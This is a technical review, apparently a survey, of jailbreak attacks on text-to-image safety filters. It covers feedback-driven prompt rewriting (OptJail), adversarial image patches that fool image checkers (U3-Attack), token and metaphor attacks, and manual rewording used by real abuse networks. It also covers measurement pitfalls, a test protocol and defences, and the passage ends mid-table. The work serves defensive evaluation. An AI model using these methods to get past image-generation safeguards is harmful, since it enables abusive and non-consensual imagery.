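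minimise the sum of ‖ protected(z, s) − original(z, concept) ‖²

This roughly reverses the training that erased the concept. It needs both models, and they must be similar enough that their noise estimates can be compared. Prompting4Debugging has the same requirements, so it can't be run against an online service, and Hsu and colleagues left it out of their comparison for that reason.

Ring-A-Bell needs only a text encoder on the attacker's own machine. It searches with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the best candidates, so it uses the encoder's output vectors but not its gradients.

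### What the service reveals

In the metaphor attack's threat model, the attacker sees either a picture or a refusal. Real services often reveal more. Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) shows that Microsoft's Bing Image Creator displayed one message when it refused a prompt and another when it withheld a finished picture. An attacker could therefore tell whether to change the wording or the image.

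Services for software developers can be more specific. Google Cloud's guide to Gemini image generation lists codes for 13 categories of blocked content, such as violence and hate. All but one of the codes show whether the prompt or the picture caused the block. OpenAI's API can give similar information. *API Issue*, a user's post in the company's developer forum, quotes an error message that lists the stage of the block as "output" and the category as sexual.

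A numerical score could help an attacker even more, because they can use it to tell whether a refused prompt is getting closer to acceptance. Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* describes an option to return rounded safety scores for the input and output of Imagen, another of Google's image generators. However, Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* explains that these scores don't correspond one-to-one with the filters and that Google withholds the scores of some sensitive filters. An attacker who lowers a visible score might therefore be no closer to passing the filter.

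All this information also helps honest developers find out why a harmless request failed.

### OptJail: an attack that uses reasons for refusal

*Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents OptJail, an attack that can use such feedback. A language model repeatedly rewrites a refused prompt. After each failure, it receives the filter's response and, if the image model produced a picture, a score for how well the picture matches the original request. OptJail also has the image model add a harmless safety symbol to the picture, which draws the image checker's attention away from the rest.

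The attacker in this threat model doesn't know which filters the service uses. They can see whether the prompt passed, any reason the service gives for a refusal, the picture, and whether the image checker blocked it. They also have a public language model with open weights and CLIP, which is also public. The threat model leaves out rate limits and account abuse.

Chen and colleagues measured how much the feedback contributes by adding parts of the method one at a time. They tested 200 mostly sexual prompts against ShieldLM, a prompt filter based on a language model.

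| Version of the attack | Prompts that passed the filter | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite | 29.5% | 1.0 |
| Repeated rewrites, no feedback | 47.0% | 22.4 |
| With the filter's response | 91.5% | 14.5 |
| With the picture-match score as well | 88% | 11.3 |
| With earlier failures as examples as well | 99.0% | 8.5 |

Feedback from the filter helped much more than extra attempts did. But the rewriter received both the filter's decision and its stated reason, so the experiment doesn't show how well the attack would work against a service that refuses without explanation.

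Tests on simpler filters, which give no reasons, could have shown how much stated reasons help an attack. Chen and colleagues report pass rates for prompts made separately against each of six text filters, and for prompts made against ShieldLM and reused on the other five. The two sets of pass rates are identical for all six filters, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. For the DeepSeek-V3 filter, for example, both rates are 83.5%, but another table in the paper lists 87.5% for prompts made directly against it. One set is probably mislabelled, so the value of stated reasons is still unknown.

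In these experiments, the attacker also received ShieldLM's full explanation. The Google and OpenAI messages described above give only a stage or a category, more than a bare refusal but much less than an explanation. Against DALL·E 3, Chen and colleagues sent the finished prompts without using any feedback, and 84% passed. That result shows that the prompts transfer to a closed service, but it doesn't test whether an attacker can learn from such a service's refusals.

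A model with concept erasure gives the attacker even less information, because it returns a sanitised picture instead of a refusal. For those models, Chen and colleagues changed OptJail to continue until the picture contained unsafe content. An attacker would need their own way to detect that content.

### Queries, skill and tools

OptJail succeeded on 63% of prompts within five queries, 78% within ten and 99% within 50. A limit of ten attempts per request would therefore have stopped the attack on only about a fifth of the prompts. These success rates seem to leave out the image checker, because the final rate matches the text filter's pass rate, and the strongest image checker passed only 75.5% of the pictures. The attack also generates extra pictures to choose a safety symbol, but the reported 8.5 queries per success doesn't rise when that step is added, so the true number is probably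 higher.

Papers also differ in how they count queries. According to OpenAI's developer reference, one request can return up to ten pictures, so a test that needs eight pictures could count as one query or eight. The difference hardly matters to an attacker who pays by the picture, but it matters much more if the company counts refused requests and suspends accounts.

Some attacks require more skill than others, though published code reduces the difference. The papers on U3-Attack, Ring-A-Bell, the metaphor attack and JANUS all came with code, while Chen and colleagues plan to restrict theirs to academics. Attackers don't need much equipment either. Yan and colleagues ran U3-Attack on a single high-end consumer graphics card. According to *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, unskilled users can also succeed with simple rephrasing.

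An attack that uses outside tools can depend on the companies that provide them. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4 to reword prompts, so their attack relied on a second company's service, which could have refused the requests. OptJail's language model runs on the attacker's own machine, where no company can cut off access.

### The attacks compared

The table shows what each attack needs during preparation. "Inside access" means access to the weights, gradients or internal vectors of a component, which may be a public copy.

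| Attack | Inside access | Picture upload | Feedback | Main outside tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U3-Attack, image patch | Image checker | Yes | Inputs and outputs of an inpainting model | Unsafe pictures for training |
| U3-Attack, substitute strings | Text encoder | No | None | List of sensitive words |
| Ring-A-Bell | Text encoder | No | None | Pairs of texts |
| Perception-guided | None | No | None | Language model |
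| Metaphor-based | None | No | Picture or refusal | Language model, image-text matching model |
| JANUS | Token vectors from a text encoder | No | Picture or refusal | Detector for unsafe pictures |
| OptJail | None | No | Picture or refusal, with any stated reason | Language model, CLIP |

The entry for JANUS differs from its stated threat model. Zheng and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot access the model's parameters and sees only pictures or rejection messages. But JANUS builds its prompt distributions from the text encoder's table of token vectors, which the paper defines as part of the image system. This table is public for Stable Diffusion, but an attacker targeting DALL·E 3 would need a substitute from another encoder.

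Ring-A-Bell's entry is accurate for the automatic part of the attack, but Hsu and colleagues had to edit its prompts by hand before most online services would accept them. To do this efficiently, an attacker would need to see which versions the service refused.

The attacker also trains U3-Attack's patch on finished unsafe pictures from an inpainting model, and a protected service would withhold many of those. In practice, the attacker needs a copy of such a model with the checker switched off.

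### When "black-box" is misleading

An attack is black-box if the attacker can see only a system's inputs and outputs. The label is easy to misread when it covers only one component. Yan and colleagues say their image patch works "without white-box model access", which is true of the image generator. But they calculated gradients through Stable Diffusion's built-in image checker, which is the component the patch has to defeat.

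The paper states this in its list of targets, which marks the built-in checker as white-box and the other two open checkers, MHSC and Q16, as black-box. The shared patch was far less successful against those two, and those are the results that matter to a company with a private checker.

Keeping the generator's weights secret may not provide much protection either. Yan and colleagues first trained a patch with gradients from both the generator and the checker, which took 57.8 hours and produced a patch that worked on 70.5% of pictures. Their own method used only the checker's gradients and the generator's outputs, took 13.7 hours and worked on 95.1%. The results aren't directly comparable, because the first patch started from a random pattern and the second from one already trained against the checker. Still, their method didn't need the generator's weights.

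An attack described as "black-box" may also rely on a public component that the target shares. U3-Attack's substitute strings come from CLIP's public text encoder. If the target is a version of Stable Diffusion with concepts erased from its denoising network, the attacker has an exact copy of the target's encoder. Against a closed service, the attack depends on the service's encoder responding in a similar way.

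Yan and colleagues tried the strings on three commercial services, generating four pictures per prompt. At least one picture got through and was judged unsafe for 70.6% of prompts on Leonardo.Ai, 53.9% on Runway and 37.6% on DALL·E 3. They suggest that DALL·E 3's rate was lower because it had stricter safeguards. A different encoder could equally explain the result. So could prompt rewriting, since Huang and colleagues note that DALL·E 3 used a language model to refine prompts, which may have removed the strings before they reached the image model. Which explanation is right matters to a company that plans to change its encoder.

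An evaluator can work out what access an attack needs, without relying on its label, by asking whether it would still work if the service replaced its text encoder. The perception-guided attack should work about as well as before, because it relies on what the words describe. Ring-A-Bell's prompts and U3-Attack's strings might stop working, and the attacker would then need a copy of the new encoder to make new ones.

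### Four deployments

**Open weights at home.** A user who runs Stable Diffusion at home can inspect every component, make unlimited queries and switch the image checker off, so U3-Attack's patch gives them almost nothing, however high its success rate. If no unerased version of the model is public, restoring an erased concept can be worthwhile, but a home user can do that by retraining the model instead of searching for an adversarial prompt. Home experiments can still help find weaknesses in a checker that others run on their servers.

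**A hosted open model** has public weights but runs on a company's own servers, so the user can't switch off its safeguards. But the user can download the same model and prepare an attack locally, without leaving a record of refusals. If the host also uses the public image checker, the attacker has white-box access to an exact copy of it, and the patch's near-perfect results against that checker apply if the host allows image editing. If the host has its own checker, the attack has to transfer to it.

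In 2023, Hsu and colleagues tested Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts on Clipdrop, a hosted version of Stable Diffusion XL. The prompts needed far less editing by hand there than on DALL·E 2 or Midjourney. Clipdrop may have had an encoder close to the attacker's, or a weaker prompt filter.

Against a **closed service**, the attacker has no copy of any component and can only send inputs and see the pictures or refusals that come back (query access). The perception-guided attack, the metaphor attack and OptJail fit this case best. JANUS also fits if substitute token vectors work well enough. Ring-A-Bell and U3-Attack's strings can only be used by transfer, which means preparing them on components the attacker does have and then trying them on the service.

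All the tests of these attacks on closed services are out of date. Most of them targeted DALL·E 3, which OpenAI's developer reference lists as retired on 12 May 2026, along with DALL·E 2. The results show that query access was once enough to bypass a commercial service's safeguards, but they don't give a success rate for any current OpenAI model.

Access to a closed service also depends on how the user reaches it. OpenAI lets developers choose less restrictive moderation than the default. *API Issue*, a user's complaint, says that even at this setting the API refused requests that ChatGPT always accepted. One complaint proves little, but a published success rate is easier to interpret if the paper states which interface and moderation setting the researchers used.

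**An image-editing service** lets the user upload a picture, which may show a real person, and the upload can carry U3-Attack's patch. The patch works because an inpainting model leaves the area outside the repainted region almost unchanged, so the patch is still there when the checker examines the output. A patch trained to allow for the model's small changes worked on 95.1% of pictures after inpainting, compared with 13.1% for a patch trained only against the checker.

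A service that redraws the whole picture might distort the patch much more, and Yan and colleagues didn't test that. On OpenAI's current service, the patch would also have to get past the safety reasoning model. A patch made against Stable Diffusion's simple similarity check may have no effect on that model.

### Evidence of real use

The closest documented case involves a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. In an account from May 2025, the company alleges that six people built tools to break into its Azure OpenAI Service and other companies' AI platforms, and that ten others used the tools to get past safeguards. Microsoft says the network made thousands of abusive images, many of them sexually explicit, misogynistic, violent or hateful. *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, adds that the images allegedly included non-consensual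 intimate images of celebrities. These are allegations in a civil case, though Microsoft also says it found many of the images and shared information with known victims.

According to Microsoft, the users revised blocked prompts and shared methods that worked. When a filter rejected a celebrity's name, some described the person's appearance instead, which is a semantic attack done by hand. Others replaced letters or words with technical notation, a crude manual equivalent of a token-level attack. Microsoft says it has since addressed these methods.

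The network also had a kind of access that the academic threat models leave out. It used stolen keys that Microsoft's customers had left exposed on a public platform, and sent its traffic through a server that hid the activity. Suspending an account is a much weaker penalty when the account belongs to someone else. Chen and colleagues exclude account abuse from OptJail's threat model, which is reasonable for a test of filters, but account abuse was central to this case.

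Bellingcat documented an earlier example of manual rewording in 2023. It reported that users of the message board 4chan were abusing Bing's image generator and that the filters were easy to get around. For instance, the generator consistently refused prompts containing the word "Nazi" but accepted some that described related imagery in other terms.

Neither account mentions U3-Attack, Ring-A-Bell or any other published automated attack, and there appears to be no well-documented case of harm from one. This is only weak evidence that nobody uses them, because attacks run on a home computer leave no record with a company, and a fluent prompt in a service's logs could have been written by a program or a person. U3-Attack's patch would be easier to recognise because it is a block of meaningless pattern in the corner of the uploaded picture.

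## Measuring attack success

Huang and colleagues reported that 60.5% of the perception-guided attack's prompts for pornographic content succeeded against DALL·E 3. In *RISE*, a preprint from the company White Circle, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) tested their own reproduction of the attack on the same model and confirmed no successes. OpenAI may have tightened its checks between the two tests, and the reproduction may have been imperfect. The two teams also defined success differently. Huang and colleagues counted every prompt that got past the safety check, while Kharlapenko and colleagues counted a prompt only if a person confirmed that one of its pictures was explicit.

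### What counts as a success

Four rules are common, and the first three can each count an attempt that gave the attacker nothing useful.

| What counts as a success | Example | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt passes the filter | Huang and colleagues | A harmful picture |
| The returned picture matches the refused request | SneakyPrompt | The harmful part of the scene |
| The returned picture is harmful | Yan and colleagues | A match with the request |
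| The picture is harmful and matches the request | Chin and colleagues | – |

Suppose an attacker sends 100 prompts. The service accepts 80 of them, 50 of the returned pictures resemble what the attacker wanted, and 20 of those contain the harmful content. A paper could report a success rate of 80%, 50% or 20% for this test. It could also report 25%, by dividing the 20 harmful pictures by the 80 accepted prompts instead of all 100.

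### At least M of N pictures

Because the same prompt can give different pictures, researchers often generate several per prompt and count the prompt as a success if at least M of its N pictures succeed. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, for example, requires at least one of four pictures to pass both checks and show restricted content.

As an invented example, let each picture have a 20% chance of success, independent of the others. With four pictures,

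P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59

P(all four succeed) = 0.2⁴ = 0.0016

The same attack scores 59% under one rule and 0.16% under the other.

Independence is a strong assumption, because some prompts work much better than others. The right-hand column below shows the case where one prompt in five always works and the others never do, which keeps the average at 20%.

| Successes required | Every picture has a 20% chance | One prompt in five always works |
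|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 4 | 59% | 20% |
| At least 2 | 18% | 20% |
| At least 3 | 2.7% | 20% |
| All 4 | 0.16% | 20% |

Real attacks tend to fall between the two columns. When Yan and colleagues tried U3-Attack's substitute strings on Leonardo.Ai, 70.6% of prompts produced at least one success in four pictures and 53.5% produced at least two. If every picture had the same independent chance of success, the first figure would put that chance at 26%, and only 28% of prompts would have produced at least two successes. The successes were therefore concentrated in certain prompts.

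Large values of N can make almost any attack look good. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from research on language models. One paper reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one. The researchers had generated 392 responses to each request for the new attack and scored the most promising, but had generated only one response to each request for the older attack. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 responses.

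Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition alone by sending unaltered harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses more varied. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published attacks had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing only the number and arrangement of attempts.

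Counting an attack as successful if at least one picture is harmful is realistic for an attacker who needs only one and can keep trying. A company that wants to know how many harmful pictures reach its users needs the share of pictures that are harmful, so a useful test reports both measures.

### U3-Attack on a commercial inpainting service

Yan and colleagues combined U3-Attack's image patch with its substitute strings to attack Runway's inpainting service, which has both a prompt filter and an image checker. They tested 61 cases and counted a case as a success if at least one of four outputs succeeded.

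Three automatic classifiers labelled pictures as safe or unsafe: Stable Diffusion's built-in checker, MHSC and Q16. *UnsafeBench* (2024) describes the last two. MHSC's developers trained it on 800 labelled AI-generated pictures. Q16 compares a picture with two learned vectors, one for morally positive pictures and one for morally negative ones.

| Judge | Successes in 61 cases | Rate | 95% Wilson interval | MMA-Diffusion, implied successes |
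|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 20 | 32.8% | 22% to 45% | 7 |
| Built-in checker | 22 | 36.1% | 25% to 49% | 5 |
| MHSC | 24 | 39.3% | 28% to 52% | 6 |

The Wilson interval shows how far a rate from a small sample could plausibly lie from the long-run rate. For p successes as a share of n cases, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

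For 22 successes in 61 cases, the 95% Wilson interval is 0.369 ± 0.117, or about 25% to 49%. The uncertainty from the small sample is much larger than the difference between the judges' totals.

The interval doesn't account for mistakes by the judge. The three similar totals don't rule out such mistakes either, because Yan and colleagues don't report whether the judges flagged the same cases. Two judges could flag 20 and 22 of the 61 cases without flagging any of the same ones.

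The judge also affects the comparison with MMA-Diffusion. Yan and colleagues report leads of 28, 30 and 21 percentage points, which we used to calculate the numbers in the last column. They claim about four times MMA-Diffusion's success rate, but the ratio is 4.4 with the built-in checker, 4.0 with MHSC and 2.9 with Q16. Even the smallest lead is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

### Why a test needs a baseline

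Like U3-Attack's tests on erased models, the Runway comparison doesn't include the original, undisguised requests, so it can't show how much the attack added.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *T2I-RiskyPrompt* from 12,251 prompts, some from older collections and some newly written with GPT-4o's help. They clarified the wording, removed near-duplicates and sorted the prompts into categories. They then generated two pictures for each prompt with Stable Diffusion 3 and two with FLUX. Reviewers discarded prompts whose pictures lacked the intended harmful element and described that element for the rest. This left 6,432 prompts in 14 subcategories of pornography, violence, disturbing content, illegal activity, copyright infringement and political sensitivity.

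A prompt succeeds if at least one of two pictures contains the recorded element. A vision-language model judges this using a description of the element. With the description, the best model identified 91.8% of risky pictures, compared with 71.0% when it had only a general definition of the category. These figures seem to cover only pictures already known to be risky, so they don't show how often the model would flag a harmless one. Naming the element in the question might also make the model more likely to answer yes.

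Prompt selection also affects comparisons between image models. Stable Diffusion 3 produced risky pictures for 92.3% of prompts, the highest rate of the eight models tested, but it was also used to help decide which prompts stayed in the benchmark.

To compare attacks, Zhang and colleagues drew 50 prompts from each subcategory, 700 in all, and tested five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with different filters. The DACA attack splits a scene into harmless parts. The table shows the share of prompts that produced a risky picture despite the filter, averaged over the subcategories.

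| Filter | No attack | MMA-Diffusion | SneakyPrompt | DACA | Perception-guided | Metaphor-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 2% | 64% | 17% | 10% | 22% | 41% |
| Text classifier | 19% | 23% | 40% | 27% | 27% | 52% |
| Image classifier | 67% | 76% | 71% | 75% | 75% | 79% |
| Q16 | 47% | 58% | 53% | 56% | 57% | 54% |
| All four together | 0% | 5% | 9% | 3% | 5% | 25% |

The metaphor attack has the highest success rate in the table, 79% against the image classifier, but it added only 12 percentage points, because 67% of the original prompts already got risky pictures past that classifier. Its 25% success rate against all four filters together is much better evidence that the attack works, because the original prompts scored zero.

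The image classifier let so much through because it mainly recognises pornography. In a separate test it detected 97.8% of explicit pornographic pictures but only 2.6% of those with weapons or conflict. SneakyPrompt left the rate unchanged in 11 of the 14 subcategories, probably because most of those prompts weren't being blocked in the first place.

The keyword list's baseline is less certain. On the full benchmark, 12% of the original prompts got past the list, compared with 2% in the attack test, and sampling error can't explain a gap that large. If 12% is the right baseline, DACA's 10% is no improvement over the original prompts. The headings of eight subcategories in the attack results also seem to be in the wrong order, because the rates without an attack match the paper's other results only when the headings are rearranged. This doesn't affect the averages.

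Four of the benchmark's six authors also developed the metaphor attack, which ranked first against three of the five defences, so an independent replication would be useful.

### How well automatic judges agree with people

A judge's precision is the share of the pictures it flags that are harmful, and its recall is the share of harmful pictures that it flags. Kharlapenko and colleagues measured both against human labels for about 1,300 pictures from several services. The table gives precision, then recall, for nudity. NudeNet is a detector of exposed body parts that many papers use, and InternVL2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are vision-language models.

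| Service | NudeNet | InternVL2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 67% / 8% | 35% / 79% | 67% / 70% |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 71% / 24% | 33% / 95% | 68% / 71% |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 17% / 5% | 29% / 95% | 56% / 91% |

NudeNet missed most of the explicit pictures, while about two-thirds of the pictures InternVL2 flagged were not explicit. *Reason2Attack* (2025) also uses InternVL2 as its judge, but asks it several questions about each picture and takes a vote on the answers, which may reduce false alarms.

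These results may overstate Gemini's performance because the researchers used human labels to write its instructions and choose its cut-off. Their own team produced the labels and counted borderline pictures as negative, which lowers the precision of any judge that flags them.

Still, they make it hard to apply a detector's error rate from one setting to another. *Mind the Trojan Horse* (2025) found that NudeNet missed between 4.4% and 14.4% of unsafe pictures, but it missed 92% in the DALL·E 3 test. One likely reason is that OpenAI's own checks had already removed the easily recognised pictures.

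The detector's settings matter too, so readers need to know which NudeNet version, categories and cut-off a paper used to understand how it scored its pictures. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) follows earlier practice by using an older version with four body-part categories for the Ring-A-Bell prompts and a newer one with six categories for other attacks. Its cut-off is 0.45 in some experiments and 0.6 in others.

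Two of the judges in the U3-Attack test also did poorly elsewhere. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three judges with human labels on 400 generated pictures. Stable Diffusion's built-in checker matched the human labels on 59.0% of them, a classifier from the Unsafe Diffusion project (apparently MHSC) on 73.5%, and OpenAI's moderation service on 89.2%. Q16 detected only 10.5% of the explicit pornographic pictures in T2I-RiskyPrompt, which makes it a questionable choice for a test about nudity.

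People don't always agree with each other, either. Researchers measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In the study by Kharlapenko and colleagues, kappa was 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity, but 0.24 to 0.38 for hate, suicide, self-injury and graphic violence. With so much disagreement, an automatic judge has no clear standard to meet. Agreement can be much better on a narrower question. When Ying and colleagues tested harmful writing, the kappa between their automatic judge and the majority of three volunteers was 0.85.

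### How judge errors distort a comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a judge's errors. If a is the true success rate, r is the judge's recall and f is the share of harmless results that it wrongly flags, the expected measured rate is

r × a + f × (1 − a)

A hypothetical judge with r = 0.9 and f = 0.1 flags 90% of harmful pictures and 10% of harmless ones. If half of all pictures are harmful, the measured rate is 0.45 + 0.05 = 50%, which is correct. If only 2% are harmful, the measured rate is 0.018 + 0.098 = 11.6%, almost six times the true rate. A judge that looks accurate on an unprotected model can therefore greatly exaggerate an attack's success on a well-protected service, where nearly all the pictures are harmless.

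The errors can also differ between the methods being compared. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) tested two ways of strengthening the SLD defence against MMA-Diffusion's prompts. Five doctoral students labelled 1,000 pictures per method without knowing which method produced each one.

| Judge | Unsafe pictures, older method | Unsafe pictures, new method | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 29.7% | 16.9% | 43% |
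| Q16 | 31.2% | 18.1% | 42% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.2% | 12.1% | 70% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 43.1% | 12.8% | 70% |
| People | 44.1% | 15.3% | 65% |

All the judges ranked the methods in the same order, but NudeNet counted too few unsafe pictures for the older method and too many for the new one. NudeNet's counts made the new method's advantage look much smaller than the students' labels did.

A consistent ranking across detectors does not prove that the success rates are reliable, although authors sometimes treat it as proof. *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) rescored its results with a second detector and presents the outcome as evidence of robustness. The success rate against one image filter fell from 100% to 84.21%, so the attack still worked, but its perfect score depended on the choice of detector.

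### Scoring an attack with the checker it was built to defeat

If an attacker trains a patch to make a checker classify unsafe pictures as safe, using that checker as the judge will undercount the attack's successes, and the undercount will grow as the patch improves. Yan and colleagues used Stable Diffusion's built-in checker both to train their patch and as one of their three judges. They largely avoided the problem by removing the patch before they scored each picture, and the checker's count of 22 was between the other two judges' counts. Using only judges that had no part in the training would have removed the remaining doubt.

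The opposite error can arise when an attacker trains a program to raise a detector's harm score, because the program can learn to produce harmless pictures that trigger the detector. Kharlapenko and colleagues looked for this error in three attacks that train a language model to write prompts. They scored each attack's pictures with the kind of judge that attack normally uses, then again with Gemini.

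| Attack | Usual judge | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 100% | 0% |
| FGPI | 55 of 75 prompts (73.3%) | 5 of 75 prompts (6.7%) |
| RPG-RT | 17 of 33 prompts (52%) | 3 of 990 pictures (0.3%) |

The last row exaggerates the fall because it compares prompts with pictures. If the three pictures came from three different prompts, the comparable rate is 3 in 33, or 9%, which is still far below 52%.

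When the researchers retrained the attacks with Gemini's score as the reward, Curiosity's success rate rose from 0% to 13%. But Gemini also did the scoring, so this result has the same weakness. Human checks of their own method, RISE, show how large the effect can be. Gemini counted 24.4% of RISE's final prompts against DALL·E 3 as successes, but people confirmed only 13.3%. The figures were 5.1% and 3.3% on GPT-Image-2, and 15.8% and 9.5% on Nano Banana 2.

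The same mistake can occur in tests of defences. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a defence that uses NudeNet to steer generation away from nudity. Because scoring the results with NudeNet could bias them, the paper also reports an evaluation with another classifier.

### A test protocol

These problems suggest a procedure for testing a service.

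1. Fix the list of requests before the test, and include only those whose fulfilment would clearly break the service's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden political prompts from one study and found that only one was a clear violation.

2. Send every request in its original form as well as in its disguised form, and generate the same number of pictures for both. If the attack tries ten rewordings with four pictures each, the original request should also get 40 pictures.

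3. Send ordinary requests too, and count how many the service refuses. These should include harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, such as medical illustrations, life drawings and first-aid posters. A service that refused everything would have a perfect score against attacks.

4. Set a limit on queries and pictures per request. Count every query, including refusals and any that the attacker used to prepare the prompt. Report the success rate per picture and the rate for at least one success.

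5. Use at least two automatic judges that played no part in building the attack or the defence. Record their versions, categories and cut-offs.

6. Have people who don't know which method produced each picture review all the flagged ones and a random sample of the others. Suppose the judges flag 100 of 1,000 pictures and reviewers confirm 60. If reviewers also find two harmful pictures in a sample of 100 from the remaining 900, about 18 more are likely among the 900. The estimated rate is then 7.8%, instead of the judges' 10% or the 6% from confirmed pictures alone.

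7. Give an interval with each rate, based on the number of requests. Four pictures from one prompt are not four independent tests. Even zero successes in 100 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%, by the Wilson formula.

8. Record the date, model version, interface and moderation setting. Kharlapenko and colleagues found GPT-Image's "low" moderation setting much more permissive than its default. A company can also change its filters without renaming the model, so a result from March may not apply in June, and any new defence needs a new test.

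### Legal and ethical limits

The design of a test must rule out sexual pictures of minors, of people who might look like minors, and of real people. Deleting such pictures afterwards is not enough, because the test would already have created them.

Careful wording helps but can't guarantee this. The nudity prompts in the U3-Attack inpainting test include nouns that can refer to children as well as adults. Image models also sometimes add people or details that nobody requested. Uploaded photographs increase the risk.

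The safest test design leaves out sexual content. A tester who controls the system can set the filter to block a harmless subject, such as dogs, and measure how often an attack gets a picture of a dog past it. This shows whether the attack works in principle, but not how well a service's nudity checks work. Testing those checks is better left to the provider, or to specialists who have legal advice and the provider's written permission.

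Making or possessing sexual pictures of children can be a serious crime even when a computer generated them, and a research purpose may be no defence. Laws on intimate pictures of adults and on what counts as authorised testing differ between the EU, the UK and the US, and can change. Before starting, testers should therefore get current legal advice for every country where testers, reviewers or servers are located. The advice should cover which pictures are illegal to create, store or send, and whether any exemption applies to the testers. A provider can authorise access to its system, but its permission doesn't make an illegal picture legal. A paid account doesn't give testers permission to attack the service, and the terms of use may forbid it.

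The tester also needs a plan in case a prohibited picture appears despite these precautions. Testing should stop at once, nobody should copy or circulate the picture, and the team should follow a reporting procedure that its lawyers approved in advance.

Reviewers need protection as well. Zhang and colleagues accepted only adult volunteers, showed them examples of what they might see, let them withdraw at any time, and gave them a ten-minute break after every 30 minutes of work.

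Researchers should first report findings privately to the provider, with the prompts, dates, model version and settings its engineers need to reproduce them. Kharlapenko and colleagues write that they coordinate with affected companies before publication. They withhold their successful prompts, attack strategies and unsafe pictures, but plan to release their test software and the judging criteria for nudity, graphic violence and self-injury. They are withholding the criteria for hate and suicide, which they consider easier to misuse.

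## Choosing defences and testing them again

Every attack exploits a weakness in the service, such as a prompt filter that checks only the words, a checker the attacker can copy, answers to repeated queries, or a model that can still draw the forbidden subject. A defence removes one of these weaknesses, so the choice depends on which attacks a company expects. For example, keeping the image checker secret won't help a prompt filter recognise metaphors. An attack that puts a patch on an uploaded picture will still work after the prompt filter is improved.

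### Predicting the picture, or looking at it

Semantic attacks rely on the gap between what a prompt means and what its picture shows. A service can try to catch them before generation by having a language model work out what the picture would show. The filter that Ying and colleagues instructed to judge intent caught most disguised requests with few false alarms.

A prompt rewriter can do similar work. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on an image generator, describes one that turns indirect requests, such as "the animal that lays eggs and produces milk", into clear instructions for the image model and can also remove unsafe content. Solving that riddle is much like decoding a metaphor, so the rewritten prompt should be easier to judge than the original. But if the service filters only the user's text, before rewriting, the rewriter could turn a metaphor that passed the filter into an explicit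 instruction that no filter checks.

*Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a defence that generates a picture before judging the prompt, because the same prompt can give a safe picture in one run and an unsafe one in the next. A vision-language model checks the prompt and picture together, then keeps or rewrites the prompt. If a prompt for a cute puppy produces a violent scene, the model rewrites the prompt even though its wording is innocent. The instructions used to build the model's training data require "zero tolerance" and list weapons and violence as unsafe, so the model would probably also rewrite the request for an oil painting of a wounded soldier.

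*GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) checks the picture while the model is still generating it. At selected steps, a classifier called the auditor examines the unfinished picture for nudity and violence and marks where they appear. A second model repaints the marked area in five ways, and the system keeps the best version that is safer, good enough in quality and close enough to the prompt. Dhoot and colleagues report that this made five attacks less successful, including two semantic attacks (the perception-guided attack and DACA).

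If none of the five repairs is acceptable, GuardPaint continues with the original picture. This is a poor default for a safety measure, and a service would still need an image checker at the end. The auditor wrongly flagged about 3% of safe test pictures. The share of safe pictures repaired unnecessarily could be higher, because another AI model supplied the test labels and either of two auditor outputs can trigger a repair.

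CSTI, a method by Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, intervenes earlier. It compares the denoising network's internal signals with and without the prompt, which shows what the prompt is adding. It summarises the difference at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, and calculates a risk score from the summary v:

score = w · v + b

The weights w and the constant b come from training on harmless prompts and plain examples of the concept, with no attack prompts. If the score is too high, generation stops after step 15.

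On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, CSTI caught 92.4% of unsafe prompts at a threshold that wrongly blocked 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. GuardT2I, which checks the prompt before generation, caught 41.8% at the same false-alarm rate. The attack prompts came mainly from token searches, and the tests did not include the perception-guided or metaphor attacks. A disguised prompt might become detectable once the model starts to generate the forbidden subject, but that still needs testing.

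CSTI's false-alarm rate rose to 8.25% on 1,600 harmless prompts chosen because they resembled unsafe ones, even after the researchers had adapted it with 200 similar prompts. GuardT2I wrongly flagged 26.1% of the same prompts, and a simple text classifier wrongly flagged 38.4%.

Some harm is hard to recognise even in the generated image. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tested checkers on images that are harmless separately but harmful in combination. Commercial moderation services missed most of the harmful combinations. General-purpose models caught more of them but also flagged more safe ones.

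| Check | Tested on | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
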